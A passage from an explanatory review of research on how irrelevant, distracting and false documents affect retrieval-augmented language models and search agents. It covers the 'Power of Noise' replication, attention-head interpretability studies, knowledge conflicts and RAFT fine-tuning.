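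Rousseau and colleagues attribute the small open agents' wrong answers to training that rewarded a narrow measure of success. But the GPT models are also likely to be much larger and to have had broader training, so the experiment can't isolate the reward as the cause. The experiment is also an extreme case, because a real search usually returns something useful eventually. The team also tested documents made to look untrustworthy or filled with errors. Averaged over all three tests and all systems, 66% of answers were right with good documents, 57% when half the documents were bad, and 30% when all were. The agents could often get past a bad result by searching again if good ones were available.

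An agent may be less likely to search again when the earlier search is presented as its own. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) tested models on identical tasks and search results in two versions, one presenting the results as the outcome of the model's own earlier action and the other presenting them to the model as an outside observer. When a model correctly searched again in only one version, it did so as the observer 91.9% of the time, staying on its existing path when the results were its own. Surface features of the results, such as their number and length, did not explain the difference.

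Distractors sometimes make agents do more work without changing the outcome much. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests agents that look up records before taking an action, with and without distractors among the records. Adding distractors led to 1.65 more look-ups per case for a DeepSeek model, 0.67 for GLM and 0.33 for Qwen, though the Qwen increase could be chance. The distractors did not make the agents more likely to submit an action. A test of final answers alone would miss the extra time and computing.

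False documents are a much more serious problem for agents than irrelevant ones. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks that require the agent to combine information from several records, such as finding which supplier held a valid safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong supplier.

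That document cut accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agents had often retrieved truthful records, but they stopped searching early and accepted the false answer, which the document stated directly. The false answer was tempting because no truthful document stated the right one in a single sentence. The first version of each task already had the agents search a large background collection of unrelated documents, and these three models still answered more than 80% correctly. Rousseau and colleagues found the same contrast in their own test, where DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions when all the documents were irrelevant and to 59.1% when they were relevant but false.

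On hard questions, an agent's main problem is still finding the gold document. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) covers 366 questions for which some agents retrieved the gold evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. Where agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average, so a long search usually means the agent hasn't found what it needs. Irrelevant text can explain only part of the 26.2% of wrong answers given after retrieving the evidence, because some of those are ordinary reasoning mistakes.

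## The claim that random documents help, and its replication

Random documents did little harm in several of the experiments above, and an earlier study claimed that they can help. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported that adding unrelated passages to a prompt raised accuracy by up to 35%. They advised developers to retrieve a few documents and fill the rest of the prompt with random ones. In 2026 a group in Amsterdam repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, but most of the benefit disappeared when they reworded the prompt and let the models write longer answers.

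### The original experiment

Cuconasu and colleagues used Natural Questions and much the same 100-word Wikipedia passages as Lewis and colleagues did. They tested four small models: Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, with 7 billion weights each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. For 10,000 questions, they put the gold document in the prompt and added either the highest-ranked distractors from a search or random passages.

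Several details of the set-up later turned out to matter. The instruction was to extract the answer from a document in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained it. The program sent the instruction, passages and question as plain text. It left out the special markers that separate the user's message from the reply in the conversations used to train chat models such as this version of Llama 2. The program cut off every answer after 15 tokens, then scored it by string matching, as Soudani and colleagues did, against a list of accepted answers. To save memory, the team rounded the models' weights to 4 bits each.

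Distractors greatly reduced accuracy. Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with the gold document alone. Adding one distractor lowered this to 45.9% when the distractor was between the gold document and the question, and to 42.8% when it came before the gold document. With 18 distractors, accuracy was 37.8% if the gold document was next to the question and 18.0% if it was in the middle.

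Random passages helped some models when the gold document was next to the question. Llama 2 scored 58.6% with 14 random passages, about two points more than with none. MPT rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. Phi-2 gained less than two points at best, and Falcon got worse. In one example, the question is who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo, and the gold document states that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. With that document alone, the model answered "Han Solo", but with added passages about a novelist and the history of Android, it answered "Lando Calrissian".

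Even in the original figures, the gain depended on the number and position of the random passages. A single random passage lowered Llama 2's score by about eight points, and the score recovered only with six or more. When the gold document came first, 14 random passages lowered the score to 35.3%.

The 35% comes from another test, in which the prompt contained real search results and was not guaranteed to include the gold document. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of 2,889 questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, or 35% of the starting score. Random Reddit posts worked slightly better than random Wikipedia passages, and even strings of random words helped.

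That starting score of 19% was suspiciously low, because at least one of the four retrieved passages contained the answer for about 48% of the questions. A model that fails so often with the answer in its prompt could improve for many reasons unrelated to random text.

### The attention explanation

Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text improves how the model distributes its attention. Attention is the calculation by which a model weights the earlier tokens of a text when it produces the next one. The weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

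H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Entropy is close to zero when one token gets nearly all the weight and highest, at ln n, when all n tokens get the same weight. Earlier research had linked very low entropy, known as entropy collapse, to faulty output. The team hypothesized that random passages prevent collapse by spreading the weights out. They tested this and found that entropy was about three times as high with random passages added as with the gold document alone.

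This is weak evidence, because a longer prompt raises the maximum entropy. Weights spread evenly over 150 tokens have an entropy of about 5.0, and over 2,250 tokens about 7.7. Some increase is likely whether or not the added text helps. A stronger test would have checked whether the questions the model got wrong were the ones with low entropy, and whether raising the entropy in some other way also corrected the answers. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle why random text helped.

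### Repeating the experiment

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, first reran the tests on Llama 2 and MPT with the original settings and reproduced the original findings. Llama 2 scored 56.5% with the gold document alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages beside it. One distractor cut its score to between 42.8% and 45.9%, depending on position. In the test with real search results, adding 15 random passages raised the score from 18.7% to 26.1%. They presented the results in July 2026 at SIGIR, the information retrieval conference that had published the original paper.

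MPT was less stable. Its score with the gold document alone was 21.7% in one set of runs and 18.1% in another, although the prompt should have been identical. That difference is almost half the gain the original paper reported for this model.

Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the settings, starting with the rounding of the weights, since it might distort attention. At full precision, MPT still gained from random passages, and the team concludes that the effect persisted. But in the same comparison, Llama 2 fell from 60.9% with the gold document alone to 53.6% with 14 random passages. Elsewhere the paper gives 61.0% for what appears to be the same 14-passage test. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but neither shows a real gain for Llama 2.

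The next tests used four newer models with 7 or 8 billion weights and kept the original prompt and 15-token limit. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 did best with the gold document alone and lost between 2.6 and 7.3 points with 14 random passages. Llama 3 seemed to benefit greatly, rising from 14.6% with the gold document alone to 68.7% with 12 random passages.

The team then read Llama 3's answers and found that 73.6% of them were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Of these, 98.5% were wrong. One question asked how many inmates were on death row in the United States, and the gold document gave the figure, 2,718. The model produced a blank line to fill in, a reference to the document and the start of another instruction. Without markers showing where its reply should begin, it had apparently continued the prompt instead of answering. Adding random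 passages made placeholders rarer, and accuracy rose. It is unclear why longer prompts would have this effect, but the rise doesn't mean that the model had become better at finding answers.

### Repairing the prompt

Mazuryk and colleagues fixed the set-up one change at a time, keeping the earlier changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the gold document next to the question.

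| Set-up | Llama 2, gold document only | Llama 2, with 14 random passages | Llama 3, gold document only | Llama 3, with 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat markers added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Five-token rule and NO-RES removed | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

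When only the chat markers are added, random passages appear to help Llama 2 by 14 points and harm Llama 3 by 32. The markers made the models answer in full sentences, many of which were cut off by the 15-token limit. For example, when asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model began by saying which document contained the answer and reached the limit partway through the document's title.

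Truncation explains almost all of Llama 3's apparent loss. When the random passages were added, the share of its answers that were wrong and cut short rose from about 15% to about 48%, which matches the fall in its score. Truncation doesn't explain Llama 2's gain, since about half of that model's answers were wrong and cut short with or without the random passages.

Llama 2 still seemed to gain 14 points from random passages after the limit went up to 100 tokens, probably because of the NO-RES instruction. With the gold document alone, 51.7% of its wrong answers contained "NO-RES", even though the document always held the answer. Random passages may have helped by putting about 1,400 words between the instruction and the question, weakening the instruction's influence. When the team removed both NO-RES and the five-token rule, the gain became a small loss. Because they removed the two together,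 we can't tell how much each contributed.

String matching also caused errors. When a model was asked whom the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, it answered "Emily Morgan" and then added "NO-RES". The gold document calls her Emily D. West, "also known as Emily Morgan", but string matching marked the answer wrong because it accepted only "Emily D. West".

With the repaired prompt, all five models scored between 0.2 and 2.6 points lower with 14 random passages than with none. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a second wording, which asked for a short answer and told the model to write that it was unsure if it didn't know. Four models again lost accuracy with the random passages, but Qwen 2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. It scored 87.1% with the first repaired prompt without them, so changing the wording helped it far more than adding random passages.

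The best prompt for this test would work badly in most real systems. It tells the model to extract an answer and gives it no way to abstain, which is harmless when the gold document is always there but makes wrong answers more likely when a search misses it. The higher token limit also makes string matching more lenient, because a 100-token answer can copy most of a 100-word passage and pass if the right words appear anywhere in it. The scores above 80% may therefore be slightly inflated, both with and without random passages.

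### Evidence from other kinds of scoring

A multiple-choice test, which can be scored without string matching, also seemed to show that noise helps. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight models the gold document with seven kinds of noise, and classed three kinds as beneficial: off-topic documents, meaningless sentences, and text mixed with links or code. The models chose between the right answer, two false ones and "Uncertain".

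The classification rests mainly on two models. On the one question set for which the team reports all eight, off-topic documents lowered the average score from 72.2% to 62.3%. Mistral 7B fell from 80.3% to 56.7%, while the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, hardly changed. Meaningless sentences raised the average to 79.6%, but most of the gain came from Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score of 29.3% with the answer in the prompt suggests that this model also had trouble with the format. The other seven models gained 2.3 points on average, or about seven of the 300 questions.

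The team proposed that noise leads to clearer reasoning and tidier answers. They compared 100 pairs of answers from each set by hand. On average, they found the reasoning clearer with noise in 37 pairs and clearer without it in 31, a difference too small to explain much.

With long answers, too, the choice of score can make random documents appear to help. In the master's thesis *Reproducing and Analyzing the “Lost in the Middle” and “The Power of Noise” Phenomenon*, Samanta (2026) tested three small models on questions that need a paragraph of explanation. The largest gains came when the "gold document" was the reference answer itself. The overlap between Llama 2's output and that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.21 to 0.49 with 24 random documents, but also to 0.43 with 24 distractors. Samanta suggests that a model given only the reference answer tends to paraphrase it, and copies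 it more closely when other text surrounds it, which would raise the overlap score. When the gold document was an ordinary source, the results were mixed.

### Cases the replication did not cover

The replication is convincing for the case it examined most closely, in which Llama 2 and Llama 3 have the gold document next to the question. It didn't rerun the test behind the 35% figure with a repaired prompt, but the same faults probably affected that test, perhaps more strongly. For over half of the questions, none of the four retrieved passages contained the answer, so the correct response under the instructions was NO-RES, but the scoring counted it as wrong. Any change that made the model guess more often would have raised its score.

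Mazuryk and colleagues also left out MPT, which had shown the largest gain with a gold document, and they didn't retest distractors with the repaired prompt. The original estimate of a 10 to 14 point loss from a single distractor may therefore be too high. Amiraz and colleagues found somewhat smaller losses with other models and another prompt, even though they chose strongly distracting passages.

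The replication tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, on one set of questions with short answers in Wikipedia. *Lost in the Evidence* (2026) repeats other experiments on the order and number of documents. It found that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate the effects of both, and that results from idealised set-ups don't always carry over to real retrieval. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, nonsense text still raised the score of a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though that gain may also depend on the prompt.

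## What happens inside a model that reads irrelevant text

Test scores show that an unrelated sentence can change a model's answer, but not how. To find out how, some researchers alter one quantity inside the model at a time and check whether the answer changes.

The models in this section are stacks of layers. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. For each token of the prompt, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLPs, small networks inside each layer, work on one token at a time and add stored associations. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the prompt's final token into a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. Raising one word's logit by 1 while the others stay the same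 multiplies that word's odds by about 2.7.

### A sentence about computers

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, used the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". They put different texts before the prompt and measured how much the logit of "Berlin" changed.

| Text placed before the prompt | What it is | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
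|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same kind of fact, another country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Unrelated sentence | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Longer unrelated sentence | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False answer | −2.6 |

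The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false answer did. That is one example, but the team tested many facts on five base models (trained only on next-word prediction), the largest with 8 billion weights. Short unrelated sentences lowered the right answer's logit by an average of 0.4 to 1.5 in four models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen 2.5. A lower logit doesn't always make the model answer wrongly. In Llama 3.1, the right answer's logit fell by 1.45, but its lead over the highest-scoring alternative shrank by only 0.28 because the alternative's logit fell too.

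### What survives and what the heads copy

The team found that the sentence about computers didn't disrupt what the model represents about Germany. As a model processes a name, its MLPs add information that favours words associated with that name. For "Germany", this effect was practically the same with and without the unrelated sentence. The MLPs did the same for "Computers", so the model's representation of the prompt included associations for both words.

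The model forms its answer at the prompt's final token, and some attention heads copy words from the unrelated text to that position. Kukreja and colleagues confirmed this by holding a head's attention fixed and swapping the word it attended to, which shifted the head's output towards the new word. These "parroting" heads differ from the better-known induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". When the researchers removed the first A, the parroting heads kept 7% to 26% of their push towards B, while the induction heads kept at most 4%.

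Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, had already measured the result of such copying, which they call contextual entrainment. Any word in the prompt becomes more likely to come next, even a single random one, and false statements have a stronger effect than true ones. When a prompt about one country's capital also mentioned another country's capital, the wrong capital rose from about 1,757th to 38th place in Llama 3.1's ranking of next words. Switching off 36 attention heads moved it back to about 1,290th. The right capital stayed in first place throughout, so entrainment alone seldom changes an easy answer. It should matter more when the right answer has a small lead.

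The effect may also be weaker in larger models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that whole sentences, even false ones, became more probable when they appeared in the prompt, but the increase was smaller in larger models.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, which would make a general repair difficult. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in the same model for 19 kinds of fact and found that the sets largely share a common core. They switched off 80 heads and measured how much of its lost lead the right answer regained. A score of 1 means it regained the whole lead, and a higher score means it regained more than it had lost. Heads found on a mixture of facts scored 1.46, slightly more than heads found for the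 exact kind of fact being tested (1.40). Heads that the searches rarely found scored 0.08.

### Why repairing the middle layers failed

Copying explains why "Computers" gains probability, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. The middle-layer heads that pick answers out of a prompt don't seem to cause this drop. They put about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% on the answer when the prompt stated it.

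Kukreja and colleagues then tried a broader repair. They ran the prompt without the unrelated text, recorded the output of every attention head in the middle third of the network at the final token, and substituted those values into the run with the unrelated text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. In Qwen 2.5, it restored nothing when the unrelated text was long.

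The repair failed because it also removed useful information. When the added text stated the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit in those four models and 33% in Qwen. The replacement values come from a run without the added text, so they lack everything the middle heads' outputs had carried from it, useful or not. Blocking the heads' attention to the unrelated text raised the right answer's logit by no more than 0.17, so most of the interference probably reaches the middle layers indirectly, through other tokens.

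### Masking about ten heads

To find a narrower target, the team scored each head h on its attention a to the unrelated text and on the drop in its direct contribution D to the correct answer's logit.

score(h) = average of a × max(0, D without the text − D with the text)

They call the top scorers intrusion heads. In Llama 3.1, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the network, and none is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published.

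A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending to "Computers" leaves less attention for other tokens. With a short unrelated sentence in the prompt, a selected group of these heads moved 9% to 25% of their attention to it. What they took from the sentence raised the logits of words like "Computers" but barely affected "Berlin". The right answer lost support because the heads contributed less from the question. This loss ranged from 0.06 in Llama 3.1 to 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model.

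Masking stops a head from attending to the added text at the final token, and its remaining attention weights are scaled up to sum to 1. If a is the share of attention the head gave to the added text, and U is the part of its output that comes from everything else, the output becomes U / (1 − a). For a head that gave 20% of its attention to the unrelated text, masking removes that text's contribution and multiplies the rest of the output by 1.25.

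The team excluded heads that retrieve answers from the prompt, so that the model could still use helpful text. When the prompt stated the answer, masking twenty of the remaining heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at most 0.024. Masking the retrieval heads instead lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

They then tested the mask on two sets of school mathematics problems, on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and on questions about medical abstracts, all with irrelevant text added. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered, averaged over the models tested. They tested only Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on GSM-IC.

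| Test | Clean final state restored | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked, including some that retrieve answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (mathematics) | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC (mathematics) | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Mean | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

The first repair replaces the residual stream at the final token with the one from the same prompt without the irrelevant text. This isn't a practical fix, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use the model's answer to it. The 97.6% is also less informative than it looks, because the replacement happens about two layers before the end of the network, where the residual stream at the final token nearly determines the next word.

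The mask requires no clean run, and masking the same heads worked on all four tests, but the benefit varied. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama 3.1's score on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four extra paragraphs, the score was 44% with or without the mask. The PubMedQA average is 45.3% rather than 63.3% when the comparison includes only settings in which the team tested all three repairs.

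The circuit analysis doesn't fully explain these recoveries. On the simple fact prompts, short unrelated text lowered the right answer's logit in Llama 3.1 by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. Long text lowered it by 1.88, and masking raised it by 0.015. It is unclear why masking has such a small effect on these prompts and such a large one on longer tasks.

Kukreja and colleagues traced the mechanism mainly with unrelated text rather than distractors, although the HotpotQA and PubMedQA tests include passages on related subjects. The main results all come from base models with 8 billion weights or fewer, whereas most deployed models are instruction-tuned and many are far larger. The mask requires access to the model's internals and can't be used to identify irrelevant passages. When the team put a useful sentence and an unrelated one in the same fact prompt and masked both,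 the right answer became less probable in three of the five models.

### Internal signals of relevance

A better repair would use the model's own representation of which passages matter, if it has one. Yeh and Li (2026) looked for one in three larger models in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*: Gemma 3 (27 billion weights), Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next (80 billion). They compared the residual stream at the final token when the prompt held a relevant document, a distractor or a random document. In Llama 4, the representations of prompts with random documents formed a separate cluster by layer 23. Those for relevant documents and distractors stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely.

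Instruction tuning turned this difference into refusals. The table covers TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly without any documents.

| Single document in the prompt | Base model: correct | Base model: abstained | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Distractor | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
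| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

Abstaining is the right response if the model must rely on the document. But if the model could have answered the question alone, abstaining leaves the user worse off than if there had been no search. With a distractor, the tuned model also gave a wrong answer 29.7% of the time, which is consistent with the weaker internal separation.

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, tested whether a model's internal signal of relevance matches human judgment better than its stated grades do. They had six models with 4 to 9 billion weights grade passages for relevance. They also trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, to predict human grades from the residual stream. The probes worked best in the middle and late layers. Agreement with people was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0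 is chance and 1 is perfect. When any related passage counted as relevant, the probe for Llama 3.1 scored 0.35 and the model's own grades scored 0.19. Llama graded 52.5% of the passages as clearly relevant, while the human judges graded 14.7% that way.

Some of that advantage probably comes from the probes' training, which reflected how rarely people call a passage relevant. The stricter test matters more for distractors because it counts a merely related passage as irrelevant. On that test, the probes scored only 0.24 to 0.32, and all three Qwen models did better with their stated grades. The signal that separates an answer from a merely related passage is therefore weak in these models.

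Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced which tokens influenced which others in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights when a prompt mixed supporting and distracting passages. The early layers mostly connected the question's words with one another when the model answered correctly, but linked the question sooner to answer words in the passages when it answered wrongly. A classifier that used only the shape of these connections predicted whether an answer was right more accurately than the model did when asked to judge it.

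The team then changed the attention weights directly. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In later layers, they strengthened the link from the question to the answer being written. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They compared the model only with and without this change, so the result doesn't show that adjusting these particular connections caused the improvement.

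A model can also find the right passage but extract the wrong information from it. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests questions about long documents with charts and tables. When the three retrieved pages included all the gold pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower than with the gold pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but gave the wrong value. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points under the same conditions, so this failure is much rarer in some newer models.

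### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A distractor usually states something true about another subject, whereas a conflict arises when the prompt's answer to a question differs from the one in the model's weights. In a conflict, current models nearly always give the prompt's answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had first answered from memory, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. All the models tested held on to widely known facts more often than obscure ones. Telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

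A carmaker that has revised a tyre pressure wants the model to follow the prompt, but this does harm if the search returns the manual for a different car.

Models also make the opposite error, following stored knowledge over the retrieved evidence. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) breaks medical questions into separate points of reasoning and reports this error on 28.4% of those points.

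In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Rewording the question, for instance as a sentence starting "Of course", changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question also changed the results. Pythia with 2.8 billion weights gave the prompt's answer 93% of the time instead of 29%, while some Qwen3 and Ministral models gave it less often, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively. Zhang and colleagues also found that nonsense text shifted answers in both directions.

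The two candidate answers diverged clearly only in the second half of the network. Earlier work had sorted attention heads into "context heads", which favour the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour stored facts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that these roles aren't fixed, since half of the strongest context heads acted as memory heads when a coherent passage replaced the bare false statement. Switching off a fixed list of heads may therefore work for one style of document and make results worse for another, which is also a risk for the intrusion-head mask.

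Directly controlling the balance between prompt and memory may be more reliable. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Minder and others, who fine-tuned models to choose between the two. They found a single direction in one layer's activations that shifts the model toward one or the other. But shifting the model toward the whole prompt would give the sentence about 2.4 bar just as much extra weight as the one about 2.9.

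## Training models to ignore irrelevant documents, and filtering documents first

Masking attention heads recovers only part of the lost accuracy, and it works only if the developer can alter the model while it runs. More commonly, developers either train the model to answer from the right passage when the prompt also contains irrelevant documents, or remove those documents before they reach the prompt.

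### The RAFT recipe

Supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs alone gives a model no practice using documents. It can even damage the model's ability to use them, as it did for StableLM 2 in tests by Soudani and colleagues. *RAFT*, by Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), which puts documents into the training prompts.

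Each training example has a question Q, some documents and a wanted answer A*. For a share P of the questions, the documents are the gold document D* and several distractors, usually four. For the remaining questions, the developer leaves the gold document out:

share P: Q + D* + distractors → A*

share 1 − P: Q + distractors → A*

Training then works as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the target answer is longer than the bare fact. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the documents and the verified answer, and had it write out the reasoning that leads to that answer. The reasoning comes first, with the passages it relies on quoted between special markers, and the final answer follows.

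Here is the paper's example, slightly shortened. It needs two gold documents because it comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In which city is the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to? |
| Gold document | The Oberoi family is an Indian family known for its hotels, which it runs through The Oberoi Group. |
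| Distractor | A hotel in central Jakarta, run by Ritz-Carlton, stands next to a JW Marriott and shares a complex with an apartment tower. |
| Gold document | "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." |
| Wanted answer | Reason: the first gold document (quoted) connects the family to The Oberoi Group, and the second (quoted) places the group's head office in Delhi. Answer: Delhi |

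In the version without gold documents, the prompt would contain only passages like the one about Jakarta, but the target answer would still be Delhi. The published formula uses the same A* in both cases, so the model would also learn to quote documents that are not in its prompt.

### What the results show

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The PubMed questions are about biomedical research and have yes-or-no answers. The tests in the last three columns measure whether a model can write the correct line of code from a machine-learning library's documentation.

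| Method (% correct) | PubMed | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval, no training | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2 | 56.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Plain fine-tuning with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
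| RAFT with retrieval | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 84.95 | 86.86 |

The paper's largest gains, 35.25 points on HotpotQA and 76.35 on Torch Hub, are measured against Llama 2 with retrieval but without further training. That model got almost every HotpotQA question wrong even with the documents in its prompt. This looks like a formatting problem, and Zhang and colleagues also attribute the low scores to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers.

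RAFT's lead is smaller against the best alternative on each dataset. It is 12.9 points ahead on HuggingFace and 1.7 on PubMed. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it only matches plain fine-tuning, which used no documents, so the documents added almost nothing to what the model had learned in training. On HotpotQA it is 6.2 points behind GPT-3.5, a general model not trained on the task.

The table's clearest finding is that adding retrieval to a model fine-tuned without documents in its prompts lowered its score in four of the five columns, with a 26-point drop on TensorFlow Hub. A developer who plans to use retrieval should therefore include documents in the training prompts.

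Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same set of documents, as a company might with its own manuals, and didn't test whether the skill carries over to new documents.

### The quotations, the missing gold document and the number of distractors

RAFT adds documents to the training prompt and reasoning to the answer. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the reasoning. On HuggingFace it scored 59.1%, about the same as plain fine-tuning without documents, and adding the reasoning raised the score by 14.9 points. The reasoning also added 9.7 points on HotpotQA and 5.0 on PubMed, but it lowered the score on Torch Hub by 1.6 points. They say the reasoning helps because a model trained on very short answers soon overfits.

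A model can give the right answer with wrong reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks for a screenwriter who worked on *Evolution* and on a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave the title of the second film, *The Family Man*, instead of the screenwriter's name. The RAFT model correctly answered "David Weissman", but its reasoning described *Evolution* as the film with Cage and Leoni, contradicting a document in the prompt.

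The evidence for leaving the gold document out of some training examples is weak. Zhang and colleagues varied P, the percentage of examples that keep the gold document, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best values were 40%, 60% and 100%, depending on the dataset, so on one of the three it was best never to remove the document. They conclude that removing it some of the time helps, and mention 80% as a setting that worked. But every test prompt in this experiment contained the gold document and four distractors, so the results don't show whether the altered examples prepare the model for prompts without the gold document.

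The evidence for training with distractors is stronger. Models trained on the gold document alone did poorly when the test prompt held the top three search results. The best number of distractors to include with one gold document was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, but the standard recipe uses four distractors. Training with distractors also made accuracy vary less with the number of documents at test time.

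### Memory, guessing and abstention

Zhang and colleagues write that removing the gold document compels the model to memorise answers. Suppose the correct answer is 2.9 bar, but the training prompt contains only four distractors, including the sentence about 2.4 bar for a lightly loaded car. Training can then lower the loss only by raising the probability of "2.9" without support from the prompt. After enough such examples, the model may have stored that fact in its weights and learned not to copy the 2.4.

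The effect is different for questions that the training examples didn't cover. If none of them included the tyre pressure, the model can't answer from memory. But it has had a lot of practice at giving a definite answer when the documents contain none, so it will probably guess. It would be much safer for the driver if the model said it didn't know.

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but they taught models to abstain when the gold passage was missing instead of answering from memory. They trained small models on questions about the financial rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, with P = 0.7, so 70% of prompts held the gold passage and three distractors, and the other 30% held four distractors. GPT-4o mini wrote the target answers under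 an instruction to use only the supplied documents and to state when these didn't settle the question. A reactor-operator trial, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), trains on whatever its retriever returns and keeps the same target answer whether or not the gold passage is included. Comparing results from "RAFT" systems therefore requires checking which version the developers used.

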